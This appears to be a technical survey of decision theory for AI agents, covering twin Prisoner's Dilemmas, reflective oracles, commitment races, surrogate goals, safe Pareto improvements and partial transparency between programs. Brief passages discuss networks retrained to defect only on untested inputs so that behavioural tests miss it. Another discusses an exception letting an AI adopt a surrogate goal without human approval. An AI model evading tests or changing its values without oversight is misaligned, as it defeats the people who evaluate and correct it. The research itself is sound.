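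The other half of ρ is the agent's self-model, ρ(a | h), which is the probability it gives to its own next action. An agent that plans over an unlimited future replaces these probabilities with the policy it is evaluating, so it does not use the self-model in its planning. An agent that does less computation compares only its possible next actions and relies on the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. As the self-model learns that the agent keeps improving on its predicted behaviour, it predicts further improvement, and the agent plans as if it were looking further ahead. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that looks ahead a fixed number of steps can fall short of its best response forever, even when its hypotheses include the truth. Agents whose planning depth grows without limit avoid this failure.

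### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma, round by round

Suppose two identical agents of this kind play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used so far, and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to the other running the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. The agents have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move.

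Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made all the moves seen so far. If the players are copies, a single draw explains both players' moves, so this hypothesis has weight αm. If they are independent, two separate draws must each have produced those moves, so the weight is (1 − α)m². The probability q that the other player is a copy is therefore

q = αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

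When the agent considers its next move, conditioning on cooperation leaves q unchanged but rules out every universe in which the agent defects now. In the remaining universes with a copy, the other player therefore cooperates too. This is the same calculation an FDT agent makes when it assigns probability q to its twin running the same function. Cooperating is worth 3q − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates when q is above one third. Unlike the FDT agent, which had to be given this probability, this agent revises it as it plays.

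For example, let α be 0.1, and suppose that half of all policies defect in the first round, a quarter defect in the first two and an eighth in the first three.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | q | Gain from cooperating | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.70 | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | −0.45 | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | −0.08 | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | 0.41 | Cooperate |

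Matching moves are evidence that the other agent is a copy, even when the moves are defections. After three rounds the evidence is strong enough that both agents switch to cooperation in the fourth. Further matching moves can only raise q, so the agents never switch back.

Whether the agents reach cooperation depends on the prior. Some policies defect forever against a defector, so m never falls below their total weight in the prior, m∞. The agents reach cooperation only if α is greater than m∞ / (2 + m∞). If m∞ is 5%, α must be above about 2.4%. Below that, both agents defect forever, because they never observe anything that gives them a reason to cooperate.

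Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue for a large α. A universe with two copies of a program takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs of the same complexity. They prove that a prior based on description length always links an agent's policy to its environment, and that the link between particular policies and environments can be arbitrarily strong. But this does not make α large, because there are many more universes with two different programs, and their combined weight may exceed that of the universes with copies. The balance depends on the programming language used to measure description length. "Always defect" is also a very short program in most languages, which raises m∞ and therefore the value α has to exceed.

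A learner that leaves itself out of its model can also cooperate with its twin here, but for a mistaken reason. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves, so it cooperates because it thinks its move causes the twin's. They show that in the general setting, where an environment may respond to actions in any way, agents have the same possible equilibria under their own beliefs whether or not they model themselves. Modelling itself then gives an agent a better reason to take the matching moves seriously from the start.

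### Closer to EDT than to FDT

The embedded best response is a form of EDT, as Meulemans and colleagues say. They argue that CDT is right for an agent that acts on a system from outside, but that an agent inside the system should not treat its choice as an outside intervention. An agent that had the same universes but updated its weights only on percepts would follow CDT and defect against its twin.

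They also claim to capture much of what FDT was meant to achieve, without using logical counterfactuals. When the agent considers cooperating, it moves weight to universes in which it is running a program that cooperates, rather than supposing that a fixed program returns something it does not return. This resembles Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, and treat that supposition as evidence.

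The agent no longer acts as FDT recommends in problems where updatelessness matters. It conditions on everything it has seen, so, like an ordinary EDT agent, it takes both boxes in Transparent Newcomb and pays in XOR blackmail. Meulemans and colleagues left out FDT and versions of EDT that evaluate whole policies because they found them hard to formalise for agents that act step by step.

### Reflective oracles

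In the twin example, the agents' lists happen to include the policies that the agents end up following. A general learner needs a list that contains every computable universe and the universes that contain learners using that same list. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made this possible in 2015 with reflective oracles.

A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult the oracle itself. A reflective oracle does answer questions about programs that consult it. Each question has the form "does program M, on input x, return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. This freedom prevents paradoxes such as the following program:

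```
def liar():
    if oracle("liar returns 1 with probability above 1/2"): return 0
    else: return 1
```

If the oracle always answers yes, the program always returns 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the program always returns 1, so that answer is wrong too. The only consistent oracle answers this question yes or no with equal probability. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

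The same device solves the game in which one player wants to match the other's move and the other wants to avoid a match. Both play each move half the time. If both players want to match, several answers are consistent, and different oracles contain different ones. The players agree only because they consult the same oracle, which in effect fixes an equilibrium in advance. Meulemans and colleagues call this precomputed consistency and list it among the limitations of their theory.

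If a program might never return an output, a reflective oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. To avoid this, Meulemans and colleagues instead construct a reflective universal inductor. It answers queries about the predictions of a single universal mixture of programs, all of which can query it. Programs that never return an output contribute nothing to those predictions. However, every agent must use the same prior and can make only a limited number of queries before each action, so it can plan only approximately.

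With either device, the agents have a grain of truth. Their predictions become accurate, and their play approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium (with some added correlation when the agents see different things). In such an equilibrium, each agent responds as well as it can to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between twins qualifies, because each believes the other cooperates exactly when it does itself.

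But this is a weak standard, because outside simple repeated games, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium of this kind for some choice of beliefs. An agent may be convinced that departing from its habits would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. The agent that took $5 forever because of a bad bet about the $10 was in the same position. An embedded agent is even more likely to get stuck this way, since it can treat a departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

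Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approximate a reflective oracle with a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although the program cannot determine when a guess is final. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they see its continued assumption of unlimited computation as a serious limitation.

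### Planning for the worst member of a set

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, which drops the requirement that the agent's hypotheses include a full description of the true world. A program smaller than its world could not hold such a description. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, a hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0, with no constraint on the other bits.

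The agent scores each policy by the worst case in the set H:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over P in H of E_P[U | π]

If the agent has several hypotheses, each a set of probability distributions, it averages their worst-case values using its prior weights. If a set contains the true distribution, the agent can expect at least that set's worst-case value, even if it never learns which distribution in the set is true.

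To represent Newcomb's problem, Kosoy and Appel use one environment for each prediction. The opaque box is full if the agent is predicted to take only that box, and empty if it is predicted to take both. With these environments alone, the agent would take both boxes, since its worst case is then $1,000 instead of nothing. Kosoy and Appel therefore add an imaginary rule that any action contradicting the prediction sends the agent to "Nirvana", where its reward is infinite.

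| Policy | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nirvana is never the worst case, so the agent evaluates each policy in the environment that predicted it correctly, and it takes one box. No step requires a logical counterfactual. With the same construction, the agent also cooperates with a twin if the hypothesis is that the two moves match. If the hypothesis allows the opponent any move, the worst case is −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so the agent defects.

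Kosoy and Appel also had to change how the agent updates. If it conditioned every distribution in the set on its observations, the worst case could change and the agent could abandon a good plan. Their rule keeps track of the utility at stake in the branches that did not happen, so the agent keeps following the policy it chose at the start. It therefore pays in counterfactual mugging, as a UDT agent does.

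The method works under a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates this condition. Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box if it sees the million. In the environment where the predictor expected it to take both, the second box is empty, so the agent never sees the million and can't contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana. Its worst case is $1,000, the same as if its policy were to take both boxes, so it has no reason to prefer either policy.

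A small chance of error restores the right incentive. If the predictor puts the money in the wrong place 1% of the time, the agent will sometimes see a full box after she has predicted that it will take both. It can then contradict her prediction by taking only the full box, which makes that environment count as infinitely good. The worst-case value of one-boxing becomes $990,010, against $11,000 for two-boxing, the same values that FDT gave. Requiring a chance of error is a mild condition, since some error is always possible in practice. But the agent's choice depends on an infinite imaginary reward attached to an event that may be extremely rare.

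### What is left for a bounded learner

Real programs have neither a reflective oracle nor a complete list of universes. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version of their agent to lack a grain of truth, and they do not know how quickly its performance would decline as a result. Their convergence theorems therefore don't apply to trained networks. The guarantee that two agents' predictions of each other agree doesn't apply either, since separately trained networks share no oracle. This is less of a problem for two copies of one network, which at least make the same predictions from the same input.

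The decision rule carries over more easily. Any model that predicts a sequence of actions and observations can estimate what would follow each possible action, and the calculation for twins needs only two hypotheses and some arithmetic. The estimates are least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes, because training data for them is scarce. Infra-Bayesian agents can work with partial hypotheses, so their guarantees depend less on a perfect world model. They still have to find the worst case in a large set of distributions, which can be very hard to compute.

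In a follow-up experiment, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, not large language models, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The learners learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard training method and a new one in which the model predicts its own actions along with everything else.

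This cooperation arose from the learners' attempts to exploit each other, not from the reasoning about copies described above. Playing against many strategies taught each learner to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. An opponent could exploit this by rewarding cooperation just enough to keep it going while taking the larger share. When two learners both tried this, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This is ordinary causal influence over repeated rounds, so it does not show that a network would cooperate with its twin in a single round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) looks for an effect closer to the theory by studying whether language models cooperate when they receive signals of their similarity.

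Weis and colleagues also ran a version in which each learner received a description of its opponent at the start. This was the exact strategy if the opponent's strategy was fixed, or a label if the opponent was another learner. The learners no longer had to infer their opponent's type from its moves, and they ended up defecting against each other.

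## Threats and bargaining between readable programs

Others can trust a readable program's promises because they can check its code, but the code also shows them how the program responds to pressure. This matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two programs trying to cooperate are aiming for the same outcome. When two programs have to divide something, each prefers a different outcome, and one can use what it finds in the other's code to get a larger share.

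Suppose two programs have to divide $10, and each can insist on $8 or yield:

| | Second insists | Second yields |
|---|---|---|
| First insists | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| First yields | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Each program does best by doing the opposite of the other. This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In two of its equilibria, one program insists and the other yields. In a third, each insists with probability 60%, so both insist 36% of the time and each averages $3.20.

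### Committing before reading

Let Stubborn be a program that always insists, regardless of its opponent's code. Let Reader be a program that yields to any opponent that will always insist, and splits evenly with another Reader. When Stubborn meets Reader, Stubborn gets $8 and Reader gets $2. Yielding is Reader's best reply to Stubborn, and Stubborn profits because Reader reliably yields.

A designer choosing between these programs faces the same table, with Stubborn in place of insisting and Reader in place of yielding. If she thinks the other designer will submit Reader with probability r, Stubborn is worth 8r to her and Reader is worth 5r + 2(1 − r), so she prefers Stubborn when r is above 0.4. Two designers who both put r at 0.5 will both submit Stubborn and get nothing. The folk theorem doesn't help them, because it allows every efficient division that gives each player at least $2,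 and they would have to agree on one.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that care only about expected consequences give in to credible commitments they learn about, so each wants to commit before the others do. The order depends on what each agent has learned when it commits, rather than on clock time. An agent that reads or thinks for longer may discover a commitment that it then has reason to give in to, so it has an incentive to commit while it still knows little, even though all the agents would gain if everyone learned more first.

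In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Neither can check the other's commitment until later, so both may lock in the demand. If one AI promised to withdraw its demand on finding an incompatible one, the other would have a strong incentive to make an incompatible demand.

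### Updateless agents with different priors

An updateless agent seems better protected, because nothing it reads in an opponent's code changes the prior it uses to choose its policy. But the outcome depends on that prior. If the agent's prior puts r at 0.5, it expects $4 from behaving like Stubborn and $3.50 from behaving like Reader, so it adopts Stubborn's policy. If it then reads that its opponent is also Stubborn, it still insists and gets nothing. If its prior put r at 0.3, it would adopt Reader's policy instead. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments all at once.

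Two agents that know they are exact copies avoid the clash, since they can only both insist or both yield, and they take $5 each. Agents from different designers can't assume they will choose alike. They could let some of what they read affect their choices, but which information they used would again depend on their priors. Soto writes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that he has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would end up with compatible priors.

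### When refusing blackmail works

People often cite blackmail as a case where FDT and UDT do better than CDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives an example. Omega, a near-perfect predictor, threatens to publish something embarrassing about you unless you pay $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, and makes it only after predicting that you will pay. Omega never threatens someone known to refuse, so it is best to commit in advance to refusing. FDT and UDT agents act as if they had made this commitment. A CDT agent that has received the threat pays if it would rather lose $100 than have the material published.

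As in Schwarz's blackmail case, refusing to pay is the better policy only if refusers receive few enough threats. If publication would cost the agent $1,000 and the threatener demands $100, refusers must receive the threat less than a tenth as often as payers. Whether refusers are threatened that rarely depends on what the threatener can read.

Suppose making a threat costs $5 and carrying it out costs another $15. The threatener gains $95 from a target who pays and loses $20 on one who refuses, so a threatener who can read the target's code will threaten only payers. A threatener who cannot read the code profits from threatening everyone if more than about 17% of targets pay. A refuser in that population receives as many threats as a payer and loses $1,000 each time instead of $100. FDT and UDT would then recommend paying, unless so many other targets run the same decision function that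 their refusal would bring the share of payers below that threshold.

Refusal also fails to deter someone who would gain from doing the harm anyway. The hardest case is a threatener whose program threatens everyone and always carries out its threats, whatever it reads. Refusing such a program only brings on the harm, so an FDT agent that is sure it faces one will pay. But a threatener who foresees this has a reason to submit that program, and the target has a reason to submit a program that refuses even then. This is the same race as in the $10 game. The UDT agent that Soares and Fallenstein described avoided this race because the researcher blackmailing it released her virus only if she could tell from the code that the agent would pay.

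An agent that refuses threats also has to distinguish them from hard bargaining. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that modify themselves to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness. Suppose they can divide $10 in any way, but the second has no use for more than $6. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the first gets $6.25 and the second $3.75. If the first AI treats any offer below $6.25 as bullying and the second any offer below $5, their minimum demands add up to $11.25, which is more than the $10 available, and they fight even though both consider themselves reasonable.

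### Making a clash harmless

Another approach leaves the demands unchanged and reduces the damage when they conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one version in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. An agent designs its successor to care about something that doesn't matter to the agent itself, such as whether a worthless file survives. The successor gives in to threats against the file exactly as often as it would to threats to publish. If deleting the file costs the blackmailer $14 and publishing costs $15, the blackmailer will threaten the file. When the successor refuses and the blackmailer deletes the file, the original agent loses nothing.

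Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned this idea into a formal theory. In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. A country without an army would be invaded, so both representatives raise one and then play this game:

| | Second demands | Second refrains |
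|---|---|---|
| First demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war. They can tell their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side. The representatives face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. But an unarmed clash is worth 1 to each country, and every other outcome is worth what it was before.

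Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives reach in a game Γ, and u gives the original players' payoffs. A game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, with certainty, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player. The players do not need to know Π(Γ). If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the representatives play in some other way, the new instructions still leave neither country worse off.

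An agreement to share the desert for 1 each would not be safe in this sense, because a country that would otherwise have received 2 would be worse off. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes the same point about choosing whether two people play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would have played.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that removing an action that is always worse than another does not change how the representatives play, and that the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The first assumption becomes doubtful if the representatives can make further commitments of their own, as readable programs often can. Labels can undermine the second, since people often coordinate on an option because of its name or history. Finding an SPI from these assumptions is also NP-complete, so it may take too long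 in large games.

Readable programs can carry out the agreement without a court. Each country submits a program that plays the unarmed game if the other program is analogous and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this kind of construction is a program equilibrium if the default gives each player at least its minimax value. Oesterheld has since pointed out a gap in the case for SPIs. An SPI is better than the default instructions, but this doesn't explain why a player should choose it over a third set, such as always demanding the desert. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this gap in its agenda.

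### Tokens, payments and bets

Later work does not need representatives who care about invented payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the event. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) builds on token games, in which players commit to an action, and perhaps a payment, for each combination of symbols, and then choose symbols. The token game preserves the structure of the original game only if each player's payoff v becomes mv + b, where m is positive and both m and b are fixed for that player.

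In one example, two players play Chicken, and each gets −9 if they crash. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1 respectively, and if both swerve they get 3 each. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would not normally concede, but doing so produces a total of 8, compared with 6 when at least one player swerves. This lets the players turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. The 5 and 1 become 5 and 3, and the 3s become 4s, because the second player concedes and the two share the 8. If both choose the symbol for daring, they randomise between crashing and both swerving, which gives each of them −2 on average instead of −9.

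This method cannot improve the $10 game. In either $8–$2 split, neither player can gain without the other losing, so both splits must stay the same. A formula of the form mv + b that leaves two values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, so a clash still gives zero.

The players can do better by selling an outsider a contract that depends on the symbols they choose. Suppose the two programs promise a buyer the whole $10 if both choose the symbol for insisting. In that case they take the money peacefully and hand it over, so they earn nothing from the game, just as in a clash. A buyer who thinks the chance of this is 36% will pay up to $3.60 for the contract. At that price, each program keeps $1.80 whatever happens. The game is otherwise the same, so if they play as before, each averages $5 instead of $3.20. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such contracts can produce an SPI in essentially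 every game whose total payoff is not constant. In randomly generated games, their methods found SPIs more often than earlier methods did, and payments between players helped especially.

### Renegotiation programs

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, players assign no probabilities to how their representatives will play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether designers who have such beliefs and submit programs independently would still want an SPI. Each designer chooses the program that is best given her beliefs, which may be wrong.

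In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each designer may think the other's program will probably give way to one that never changes its choice. Both then submit programs of that kind, and the meeting doesn't happen.

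A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default and adds a second attempt:

```
def Renegotiator(opponent):
    if opponent is not a renegotiation program: return default(opponent)
    outcome = what the two default programs do against each other
    if both programs propose the same improvement on outcome:
        play your part of the improvement
    else: play your part of outcome
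```

If both programs propose slot 3 whenever their defaults pick different slots, the owners each get 1 instead of 0. In this setting, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a transformation of the submitted programs that never lowers any player's payoff, whatever the original programs were, and sometimes raises one. Adding the same renegotiation step to both programs meets this definition.

A designer also has a self-interested reason to add the renegotiation step. If the two programs' proposals match, she gets at least as much as she would have without it. If the proposals differ, or the opponent does not renegotiate, both programs act on their defaults and she gets the same as she would have anyway. This argument assumes that opponents that do not renegotiate treat her program exactly as they would treat its default alone. The assumption would fail if a designer who wanted to discourage renegotiation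 wrote a program that insists on its demand against any program containing the step, but DiGiovanni and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone would punish a program for containing it.

The designers still have to propose the same improvement, which could bring back the original disagreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for another. The designers don't need to bargain over the rule, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result from a different rule.

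Each program's set can depend on the other's. If it couldn't, adding a modest outcome as a precaution could leave the designer worse off, because the rule might select that outcome when the opponent would have accepted one better for the designer.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that these programs can guarantee each player the payoff it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it, which they call the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes give the owners 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, so each owner's minimum is 1. In the proof, each designer adds outcomes to her set that may be better for her but give the opponent no more than the larger of its minimum and the payoff it was already getting. The opponent therefore gains nothing by excluding outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. When both designers add these outcomes, their sets overlap and neither player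 gets less than its minimum.

The value of this guarantee depends on how bad a clash is. If two programs could divide $10 in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each would be to get nothing, which is no better than a clash that pays nothing. If a clash also destroyed $100 of each player's property, the guarantee would save each of them $100.

The result requires programs that always halt, exact knowledge of one another's code and payoffs, and a belief that opponents will not punish the added outcomes. It does not determine whether the players get 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may end up only just above the minimum even after many rounds of renegotiation that each improve on the last. If each player expects the other to concede nearly everything in the final round, both concede very little in earlier rounds.

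### How a fallback changes the demands

Renegotiation is safe for a given pair of default programs, but designers who expect it to improve the outcome of a clash may choose tougher defaults. In the $10 game, the Pareto meet minimum is $2 each. Suppose both programs are sure to receive $2 if both insist. Insisting then earns $8 against a program that yields, compared with $5 for yielding, and either choice earns $2 against a program that insists. A designer never earns less by insisting, so both insist and get $2 each, less than the $3.20 they averaged in the equilibrium where each insisted 60% of the time.

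The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda reports a related flaw in DiGiovanni and colleagues' construction and credits Lukas Finnveden with identifying it. The program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses this kind of renegotiation, so the opponent risks little by bargaining harder. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents that do not bargain harder because of it, but the group has not yet confirmed that this works formally.

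The agenda describes two standards for such a condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not its opponent joins the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the opponent would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a fallback, meets the first standard and fails the second.

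A reader can run a program against opponents that join and opponents that don't, and compare how it treats them. This needs no logical counterfactual, because only the program's input changes. But the finished code may not reveal what its designer would have written if she had expected no fallback. The group does not yet know whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets its demands has something to lose from the threats those demands provoke.

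The order of commitments also matters because a program that has already locked in an unconditional demand may be unable to join an SPI later. Ordinary safety rules could also prevent an AI from joining one. In one of the agenda's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve the change, so the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

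## Neural networks that others can read only in part

Renegotiation programs can check whether an opponent's code contains the right lines, but a trained network has no such lines. Someone who downloads its weights can run it on any input, yet she can't work out from the weights what it will do on inputs she hasn't tried. Training a second network to read the first is also hard. If the two are the same size, the second must take in as many numbers as it has weights, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

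Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues pointed out this difficulty in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). They knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to read each other in full, and they asked what two players could achieve if each saw only a single number.

### One number in place of the code

In their model, each player submits a policy. Before it picks a move, the policy receives a number that measures how much it differs from the other player's policy. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that the same code base produced them both.

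Suppose a policy consists of a threshold θ, and cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. The observed difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each player. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate and each player gets 2.

Now suppose the first designer lowers her threshold to 1 − d, with d at most one half, so that her policy defects more often. Both policies then observe a difference of d plus noise. Hers cooperates with probability 1 − 2d and the other with probability 1 − d, so she earns

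3(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 2 − d.

A designer who lowers her threshold saves 2d by cooperating less, but loses 3d because the other policy cooperates less too. Raising her threshold also makes the policies less similar and saves her nothing. Thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium, as is any other threshold between 0 and 1 that both designers share, though lower thresholds produce less cooperation. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

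Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such signals. An outcome can arise in equilibrium under some difference signal exactly when it gives every player at least its minimax value, so one number can support as much cooperation as full access to code. The proof reuses Tennenholtz's construction, except that the issuer of the signal compares the policies and reports only whether both players submitted the assigned ones. The theorem doesn't provide a method for comparing two networks.

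More natural signals narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose the signal treats the players alike, is lowest between copies, and carries little information when it is high. Then, in a symmetric game where each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must give both players the same payoff. Otherwise the player with the lower payoff could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out the unequal payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5 that Tennenholtz's theorem allowed. The game of dividing $10 lacks the required structure, so the result does not determine who gets the $8.

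To find out whether networks could learn to cooperate this way, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which each move is a mathematical function. A player cooperates to the extent that its function is close to one target function and defects to the extent that it is close to another. Each player scores −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The signal was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. The networks took turns training against each other.

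From random starting weights, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A policy of cooperating only with similar opponents helps when the opponent already follows it, so neither network would have gained by adopting it first. In another 28 runs, each network was first trained to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began to train against each other. By the end, 26 of the pairs still cooperated in part, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77. Training can therefore reach these equilibria, but in this experiment it needed the preparatory stage.

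### When partial information changes nothing

Duclaux and colleagues treat how much programs learn about each other as something a designer can adjust. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. Under full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the correct program. If every program produces the same belief, nobody learns anything and the players are playing the ordinary game.

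Partial information about an opponent's program may also be worthless. A player can change behaviour undetectably if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every move, some other program looks the same to her opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the equilibria in which neither randomises over programs give exactly the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria in which neither randomises over actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

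To prove this, suppose that in some equilibrium a player's move is not her best reply to the opponent's move. She can switch to a program that makes the best reply but looks the same as her old one. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move, and she gains. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium.

Behavioural tests can leave players in this position. If a reader knows only how a network acts on a fixed set of test inputs, its owner can retrain it to defect on other inputs without changing any test result. Testing deters defection only if the network cannot distinguish the real game from a test. The same had to be true of the opponents that GroundedFairBot simulated. If the weights are published, the reader can run as many of her own tests as she likes, but the network may still respond to a cue in the real game that she did not think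 to include in them.

### Eight programs that know each other

Duclaux and colleagues use a library of eight programs to measure how much information cooperation needs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four, three of which come from the 2013 tournament, simulate the opponent against simple programs.

| Program | Cooperates if and only if the opponent |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | cooperates with CooperateBot |
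| DBot | defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot |

When programs are fully transparent and players can choose them at random, the game has 21 extreme equilibria, which can be mixed to build all the others. Sixteen give full cooperation and a payoff of 2, and four give mutual defection and a payoff of 0. In the remaining one, each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players then cooperate in 11 out of 18 games, and their average payoff is 1.5.

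The fully cooperative equilibria use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, and both players always choose DupocBot with probability at least one ninth, because the other two programs are exploitable. Let c be the probability of CooperateBot and t the probability of TitForTatBot. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the others, for an average of 3c. A player who switched to OBot would get 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and nothing against DupocBot, for an average of 2c + 3t. In equilibrium neither average can be above 2, so c is at most two thirds and c + t is at most eight ninths, which leaves at least one ninth for DupocBot.

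Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated which equilibrium a population would reach. Programs met at random, and a program's share of the population grew whenever it earned more than average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived.

This depends somewhat on which programs are in the library. When the researchers added two programs that each defect only against one named opponent, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two of the original pairings also depend on the open question about the length of consistency proofs. The main results assume that the proofs DupocBot needs do not fit its budget. Under the opposite assumption, the share of populations reaching full cooperation is 95.9%. Starting from a random mix of these eight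 programs is also fairly favourable to cooperation, since six of them respond to how their opponent behaves.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

With partial information, a program works out what it would do against each opponent that its belief allows. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents with which it would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level α. With a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing such an opponent. Under this rule, DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, because its actual opponent may be one of the unlikely ones with which it would not cooperate.

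Duclaux and colleagues compared behavioural signals, which make it hard for a program to distinguish opponents that act alike against most of the library, with syntactic signals, which make it hard to distinguish opponents whose source code has a similar structure. The transparency level t is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so a signal with a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits on average.

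The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
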